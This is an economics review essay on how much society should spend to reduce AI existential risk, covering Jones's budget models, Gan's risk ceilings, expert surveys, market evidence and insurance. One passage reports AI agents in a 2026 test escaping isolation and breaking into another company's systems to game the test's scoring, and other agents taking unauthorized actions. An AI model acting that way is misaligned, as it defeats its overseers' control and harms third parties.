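In Jones's growth models, society chooses how much AI risk to accept but can't pay to reduce it. In a later paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified, even with no weight on future generations. But his model seems to understate the cost of that spending, and correcting this makes the answer depend much more on how large the risk is.

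### The Covid-19 comparison

The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in the pandemic, and about 0.3 percent of its population died. Jones treats the lost output as the price people paid for safety. Many AI experts put the risk from AI at least as high as that death rate, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The pandemic was short, as Jones acknowledges, and the 0.3 percent is the death toll after people had stayed at home, so it excludes the deaths they avoided by doing so. Lashkari adds, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. But the comparison understates Jones's case in one respect, because the average Covid-19 victim lost about 14.5 years of life by Hall and colleagues' calculation,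 while the average American would lose about 40 to extinction.

### From the value of a life to a budget

If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. This is the most that eliminating the risk would be worth, so Jones also has to account for how much the spending reduces the risk.

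In his model, society has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The chance of extinction at the end of the period is δ(x), and survivors enjoy a future worth V, discounted by β. Society chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

One more dollar of safety costs u′(c) in lost consumption and gains −δ′(x) × βV. Setting these equal and multiplying both sides by x/(c × u′(c)) gives

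x/c = η × δ × βV/(c × u′(c))

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Spending as a share of consumption therefore equals effectiveness times risk times the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. For a rough lower estimate, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01, the risk at 1 percent and the value of life at 180, which is about $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. These values imply spending 1.8 percent of consumption.

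The 340 million Americans consume about $19 trillion a year, so 1.8 percent is about $340 billion. Spending 1 percent more would cost $3.4 billion and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. That would prevent an expected 340 deaths, a benefit worth $3.4 billion, so the last dollar spent brings about a dollar of benefit. The 1.8 percent is a share of a single year's consumption because the 180 is in years of consumption. Spread over ten years, it would be 0.18 percent a year.

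### The calibrated results

To get more exact answers, Jones needs a formula for how spending reduces the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how quickly risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, lowering the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. With relative risk aversion of 2, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3 percent if δ₀ is 0.5 percent.

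Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs, with 65 percent of runs favoring at least 1 percent of GDP and 33 percent favoring zero. Each run assumes that the government knows how large the risk is and how well spending works, so the average isn't necessarily the best budget for a government that doesn't know.

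The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), has almost the same abstract as the working paper, including the claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Jones also repeated the simulation results in slides from August 2025.

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input in Jones's calculation. He assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and he has no experiment or past programme to support that figure.

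### When the best budget is zero

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it gains, so that u′(y) > −δ′(0) × βV. Jones simplifies this condition to

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is the value of removing all the avoidable risk, in years of GDP. By the time the danger arrives, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and society should spend. The best budget would be zero if the spending were a fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1 percent.

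The T in this condition looks like a mistake. Removing all the avoidable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so removing half of it is worth about 0.3 years. But removing half costs a full year of GDP, whether society pays at once or over ten years. The baseline budget also costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only about 0.4 years. Jones's equations seem to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of spending in the cost.

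When the danger is ten years away, this correction has the same effect on the budget as dividing the risk by ten. The table applies Jones's formula with and without it.

| Assumptions | Best yearly budget, Jones's formula | With all ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |
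| 1% risk, only a fifth of it avoidable | 5.9% | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation also counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |

In the baseline, the first dollar spent on safety returns only about 42 cents. The correction would also raise the share of simulations with a budget of zero from one third to roughly five sixths. Jones's conclusion that society should spend several percent of GDP can still be right only if the risk is closer to 5 percent than 1 percent, if safety spending works better than he assumed, or if future generations count.

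### What the world spends now

Actual spending is far below any positive figure in the table. A column in DT Next puts spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified. If the justified amount is 1 percent of US GDP, or about $300 billion, actual spending is about $90 million a year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that spending is less than a thousandth of what it should be. One commenter replied that the comparison also needs an estimate of how much risk each dollar removes. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", though he can't say exactly what it is.

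Lashkari offers two other comparisons for safety spending. The United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change. AI investment was about 1 percent of GDP when he wrote, so spending 1 percent on safety would have matched all of it. He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both.

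In his slides, Jones suggests a smaller budget of $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, and calls it straightforward to justify. If the United States spent that much every year for ten years, the programme would break even for Americans if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. At the effectiveness Jones assumes, it would lower that chance by about 0.011 points if the risk is 1 percent and 0.057 points if it is 5 percent.

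The case for a first extra billion dollars is stronger. To be justified, it would have to be about two and a half times as effective per dollar as Jones's baseline. That is plausible when spending is so low that funders can still choose the most promising projects, but nobody has shown it.

Jones doesn't specify who would pay, but raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, suggests that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens, in proportion to its GDP. But if each government counted only its own citizens, a country of 10 million people with the same VSL as the United States would need a risk reduction 34 times larger to justify the same programme.

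### Whether a higher risk weakens the case for prevention

In Jones's model, a higher risk justifies a larger budget. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes instead that people who recognize a higher risk of extinction have less reason to invest in preventing it.

The argument is about impatience. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person discounts future benefits for both risks, multiplying a benefit t years away by (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t. Someone who cares equally about her descendants, in a population of constant size, multiplies it only by (1 − M)^t, because births replace people who die from ordinary causes but no one is born after extinction. If M rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the value she places on a benefit a century away falls from 90 percent of its full value to 37 percent, which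 makes long-term investments much less attractive.

This reasoning treats the risk as fixed, while in Jones's model spending reduces it. Growiec and Prettner allow for this, saying that people would still approve a measure they believed would lower the risk. But their paradox can hold even when prevention works. Suppose a programme permanently cuts the yearly risk of extinction, M, by a tenth, and the yearly risk of death from ordinary causes, m, is 2.5 percent. A family line can expect to last about 1/M years, and a person about 1/(m + M) years.

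| Yearly extinction risk before the programme | Years gained by a family line | Years gained by one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.84 |

The programme removes ten times as much risk in the second row, but the family line gains only a tenth as much, because the remaining risk would probably end the line soon anyway. A selfish person gains more in the second row, since she wouldn't have lived for centuries in either case. If the danger comes only once, as in Jones's model, removing a tenth of the risk is worth more to both when the risk is higher.

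The two results are compatible because Jones's applies to a single dangerous period, while the paradox applies to a danger that never ends, for people who care about distant descendants. Other lasting risks reduce the value of surviving AI, but only slightly if they are small. A background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year would shorten an expected 40 years of life to 38.5, and a risk of 1 percent would shorten it to 28.6.

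Growiec and Prettner suggest that impatience helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing extinction. But they also observe that governments act as if the risk were close to zero, and a risk that people ignore can't have made them impatient. Their mechanism is more convincing as a warning about what could happen if people came to believe in the danger but saw no way to reduce it.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

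Nobody knows how well safety research works, which also makes it hard to decide how long to delay AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper dated November, the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can keep two promises at once. The first is a ceiling on the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month given that it hasn't happened yet. The second is a deadline by which each new level of AI capability must arrive, so that a rival doesn't overtake the leading lab.

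His numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, development from there to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the regulator can allow up to 12 months of delay, which would extend development to 30 months.

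The hazard rate has two sources:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State hazard, h, is the monthly danger of operating an existing model, and it accumulates while the model is in use. Step hazard, k, is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards.

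Suppose state hazard is 1 percent a month and reaching the next level of capability adds a step hazard of 10 percent. The total hazard is 15 percent if getting there takes five months and 20 percent if it takes ten. Slowing down therefore raises the total hazard unless researchers use the extra time to make AI safer.

In the scenario, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety research, giving people a 6 percent chance of surviving a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The hazard must fall by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If a lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs about 17 of the 30 months it has.

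If safety research were only 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take all 30 months. If it were any less productive, no policy could fulfill both promises. Even 57 percent may not be enough, because the lab also needs computing power to develop the model.

Gan proposes that the lab spend a year on safety research alone and then develop AI on the original timetable. Computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late can keep to that timetable with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. With this plan, the lab can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

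At 69 percent productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed and full productivity. Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the services' five-year value because the services are worth much more later. If productivity is as high as Gan assumes, a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research also leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

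The ceiling guarantees less than these results suggest. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan's risk is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

The plan also depends on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of it became obsolete as models improved, the plan would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes, and waiting could be better. If safety research also became three times as productive over the course of that improvement, the best time to start a 12-month pause would be about nine months in, but this would lower the risk only to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

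### How far the scenario can be trusted

All these figures depend on one group's judgments, and Gan says they aren't estimates. He derived the productivity of safety research from the group's view that a system of independent risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. He then assumed this system works like a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

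Gan reports that the productivity thresholds stay the same if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but this is because he lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the chance of catastrophe were 5 percent, the hazard at full speed would peak at about 0.044 a month, and the lab could keep both promises without delay. Safety and speed therefore conflict in his paper only if the risk is high or the ceiling is much stricter than the one in the scenario.

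### Growing faster through a dangerous period

Faster progress could be safer if risk accumulates over time. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows capability research by limiting its computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research achieves nothing, because people spend longer with dangerous models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell make a similar argument about economic growth in *Existential Risk and Growth*. As Jones describes it, they suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. Faster growth could then get people through it sooner. Richer people have more reason to buy safety. In Jones's model with relative risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption.

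Suppose it takes 100 years of progress to reach a safe level of technology. State hazard is 0.5 percent a year, and the progress itself adds a total step hazard of 10 percent.

| Pace of progress | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 100 years | 0.5 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Twice as fast, 50 years | 0.25 | 0.1 | 30% |
| Twice as fast, but more careless | 0.25 | 0.4 | 48% |

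Doubling the pace helps only if it doesn't make each step much more dangerous. The argument works better for risks that people already face, such as nuclear war, than for risks that progress would create. It also requires the danger to fall eventually. If no safe level of technology exists, moving faster only brings the danger forward. Gan's main calculation makes a similar assumption by counting no hazard after AI outperforms top experts.

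### Whose computing power to use

Aschenbrenner and Trammell model the speed of progress, but a lab can also change what it works on. In Gan's scenario, a lab working at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. The safety share is well below some public commitments and proposals. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for controlling superintelligent AI.

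Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra safety research should take computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces services now but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the lab no longer needs that research and can use its computing power for customers.

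To keep costs down, the lab should take the extra computing power from customers alone if they would get more than 63.5 percent of the lab's computing power after that day. If they would get less, capability research should contribute too. Customers would get 95 percent if the lab could reuse all its research computers to serve them, but only 45 percent if it could reuse none.

In the main calculation, customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise receive during the dangerous period. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. The lab does best by spending heavily on safety early, because what it learns early protects against more of the later danger. Slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

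The answer may differ for real companies. Gan cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to purposes other than serving paying customers. If a lab uses more than about 64 percent of its computing power for capability research, that research is the cheaper source even if the lab could later reuse all its computers for customers. The 73 percent may include other uses, such as safety work, but it suggests that Gan's baseline understates how much capability research should contribute.

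His model also assumes that a single lab follows the regulator's rule. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let competing companies choose between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources in their model always speeds up the expected arrival of advanced AI, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether resources are above or below a cutoff. A subsidy for AI companies could therefore increase the danger unless the government also required them to spend it on safety.

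## Where probabilities of AI catastrophe come from, and whether insurers can price them

Jones's budgets and Gan's delays both depend on a probability of AI catastrophe that neither economist measured. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, because AI has never caused a catastrophe. Most published estimates are judgments by researchers and forecasters, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Economists have looked for other evidence in market prices, and insurers have had to decide whether to stake money on these estimates.

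### The same number for different events

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, then said that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

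Some researchers give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate is equivalent to about 33 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent a year for an estimate of 10 percent over a decade.

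According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, a panel of more than 270 experts also gave a probability of 10 percent, but for a much smaller disaster. They estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody added safeguards. The Fukushima nuclear disaster would meet that definition through its financial losses alone.

### Asking AI researchers

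Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

The latest results come from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The table compares the latest results with those of the previous round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes.

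| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer to the general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer to the general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump this much when a fairly small share of them change their minds.

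Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the version they were asked, gave at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or disempowerment. The highest share came from the group asked only about disasters caused by a failure to control AI. That group's median estimate was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, even though the narrower event can't be more likely.

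Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 didn't reply, so the results could also overstate concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitations didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that researchers already firmly worried about AI didn't produce the result, but it doesn't show what non-respondents believe. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. If non-respondents were half as likely to do so, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 percent.

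The survey could also be biased in the opposite direction, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented. Selection can have a large effect on answers to this question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a similar question was about 50 percent among the audience at a Harvard event, before the event began.

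People who are skilled at building AI aren't necessarily skilled at judging its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. People also hear one another's estimates, so a hundred similar answers may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgments. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the survey question. He thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls, and so add nothing to the case for 10 percent.

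### Forecasters and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute compares subject experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.1 percent.

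Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments, but hardly converged. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a longer exchange. The worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. If the gap came mainly from facts that one side had missed, two months of discussion should have closed more of it. The two groups disagreed less about the next few years than about the long run, so they were also unlikely to settle the matter soon.

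Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave an 8.6 percent chance. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. That is some reason to raise their estimates of AI risk, since faster progress leaves more time before 2100 in which advanced AI could cause a disaster. But the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on extinction.

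Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median date for an AI that succeeds at 80 percent of eight-hour software tasks is 2028, two years before the experts' date. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, the median superforecaster gives a 70 percent chance, and the median expert a 62 percent chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Neither figure is a good guide to the probability of extinction, which is a far larger loss.

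A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.01 percent chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that outcome is 37 percent under the first forecast and 99 percent under the second. The forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the evidence favours the second by less than 3 to 1.

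Many people also find small probabilities hard to express. The institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in" some number and were shown examples of rare events. Specialists may do better, but people who answer 5 percent haven't always thought carefully about the number.

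### Incidents that stopped short of disaster

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. Outside investigators concluded that the agents acted mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test and get around it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Other developers then disclosed unauthorized actions by their own agents.

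These incidents show that isolation can fail and that agents can act together in ways nobody approved. Anyone who had treated either as impossible should now take AI risk more seriously. To turn the incidents into a probability of catastrophe, however, an analyst needs two numbers:

yearly chance of catastrophe ≈ breaches per year × chance that a breach becomes a catastrophe

In reactor safety, precursor analysis uses an event tree to estimate how likely a fault, such as a broken pump, is to lead to a melted core. Engineers can do this because they know the steps in between. AI specialists don't agree on the steps from a computer break-in to mass death. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing,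 a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks such a project would probably fail because every step must happen in the right order and under the right conditions.

Suppose four independent steps lie between a breach and a catastrophe. If each succeeds 1 time in 10, the chance of catastrophe per breach is 1 in 10,000. If each succeeds half the time, it is 1 in 16. But the steps may not be independent. An AI that can manage the hardest step might manage all of them, and then the chance could be close to 1 in 10 even if each step succeeds only 1 time in 10. Assuming independence would then be a mistake similar to the one Rasmussen's team made with reactor parts that share a common cause of failure.

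The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence about the second number. Ten breaches without a catastrophe would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of catastrophe per breach is below about 26 percent. Even that limit holds only if future models behave like past ones. Developers replace AI models within months, whereas reactors run for decades with much the same design. Some tests are also meant to provoke dangerous behaviour, so the breach rate in tests can't be used as the daily rate in ordinary use.

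Incidents are more useful for finding faults to fix. Nobody needed an exact probability to learn from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

### Interest rates and share prices

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour might reveal more than a survey. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect advanced AI should save less, whether they expect riches or extinction. Someone who will soon be much richer doesn't need savings, and someone who will soon be dead can't use them. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Adding a yearly extinction risk δ to the Ramsey rule gives

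r = ρ + δ + γg

With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1, growth at 2 percent and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent would raise it to 11 percent, and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year would add one more point. The three economists found that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real rates. Because long-term rates were low in 2023, they concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

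This is reasonable evidence that people don't widely expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence about extinction. Ord's 10 percent risk over a century would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate, and changes in government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide that. A trader who expects extinction also has little to gain from correcting the market. She could borrow money and spend it beforehand, but she couldn't collect on a winning bet afterwards.

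AI could lower interest rates if people fear that it will make them poorer. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves the share going to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by a quarter. With a relative risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them as before (0.75^(−4)). Dividends from AI companies more than triple in that event, while other dividends rise by only a fifth. AI shares therefore pay most when households need the money most, and investors will pay a premium for them as a partial hedge.

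If the advance kills everyone, the shares are useless, so a higher chance of extinction reduces the premium, as the table shows. A price-dividend ratio is the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of the advance | Chance that it causes extinction | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | AI ratio divided by other ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
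| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

The top and bottom rows have the same relative price, but the extinction risk is zero in one and 0.2 percent a year in the other. So even if Chen's model is right, nobody can work out the extinction risk from the premium on AI shares alone.

The model is only an illustration. Without any chance of an AI advance, its assumptions imply a safe real interest rate of about 12.8 percent, far above actual rates. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of the advance, with no risk of extinction, lowers that rate to about 10.4 percent, whereas Chow and his colleagues looked for an increase. AI agents produced nearly the whole paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a preface that lists its errors, including a flawed proof about when households would block AI development. The result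 on share prices doesn't depend on that proof.

### Why insurers leave AI out

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use the same AI model, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. Expected claims are $100 million a year. But if a single flaw in the model causes all the losses, every company claims in the same year and the insurer owes $10 billion.

To be able to pay its claims, the insurer needs about $10 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $500 million a year, five times the expected claims. The premium per company is then about $60,000, compared with a little over $10,000 if the losses were independent, and many companies would rather go without insurance.

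Insurers also lack the data to check whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent or 5 percent, and the companies with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy coverage. Excluding AI from the policy may then be the insurer's safest choice.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

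In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover for AI failures through insurers at Lloyd's of London, and a new American firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began combining insurance with safety audits. Policies like these cover ordinary risks, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information, and pay only up to a limit. They should produce useful data on small claims, but the price of a $10 million policy doesn't show what it would cost to insure against a catastrophe.

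### Caps, fees and penalties for near misses

Governments have stepped in before when insurers withdrew. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress agreed to share the cost of large terrorism claims. For AI, Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that developers carry strict but limited liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance, much as reactor operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. In a separate paper, he proposed that the government insure the losses private insurers can't, and charge each developer a fee based on its risk.

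The fee is meant to restore the incentive that a liability cap weakens. If a developer's AI has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, a fair fee is $10 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the fee is $100 million. Trout would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding honest answers, but the estimates would still be limited by what the experts know.

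The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts should impose extra damages when an AI causes a small harm that could have been far worse. For example, if an incident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the developer would owe another $100 million. This would make developers pay for risks before a catastrophe bankrupts them. However, a court would need to know the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster, which the record of incidents does not include.

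### Pricing events that nobody has seen

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that analysts lack a list of what could go wrong, which they need before they can assign probabilities. Drug regulators, by comparison, know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often a drug causes it. AI specialists disagree about what to fear most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27 percent put among their top three concerns.

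Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Officials would combine the results, then repeat the process with new scenarios. Separating the two jobs should help because people who have spent weeks on a vivid scenario may overestimate its likelihood. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to price but less likely to happen exactly as written.

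American terrorism insurance already works partly like this. In 2024 a federal programme described an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, down to the street corner and the wind direction. It asked insurers to estimate how much they would pay if the attack happened, but not how likely it was. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both.

They represent total losses up to time t as

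X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the size of losses doesn't depend on how often events happen.

| Event | Frequency per year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failures of kinds already seen | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Large AI-assisted cyberattack | 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
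| AI-assisted pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $10 billion |

An insurer that relied on past claims would expect to lose $100 million a year. Adding the two scenarios raises the expected loss to $11.1 billion. If the pandemic were a tenth as likely, the expected loss would be $2.1 billion. This method is better than assuming the future will resemble the past, and it shows officials which guess matters most. But the estimate still depends on that guess, and it leaves out any disaster the scenario team hasn't imagined.

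### Whether policy should use these numbers

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on comparable past events, a tested theory or personal judgment. Extinction from AI has no comparable past events, and no theory predicts it the way orbital mechanics predicts an asteroid's path. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and no one can tell from their track records whose judgment about extinction is best. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

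Shendruk (2026) similarly complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Hubinger's 10 percent estimate sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also restates his "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which raises the implied annual risk from about 1 percent to about 2.4 percent. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in the Scripps News report that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Forecasts of smaller disasters can meet her test because people will eventually be able to check them, but forecasts of extinction can't be checked in time to be useful.

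AI Impacts agrees that researchers' guesses aren't reliable forecasts but replies that every policy is a bet on some guess about the future. Suppose a $1 billion measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. The measure breaks even if that risk is 0.1 percent, so a government that rejects it because of the cost is acting as if the risk were lower. A government that refuses to state a probability is still making a bet, and its bet is harder to criticize.

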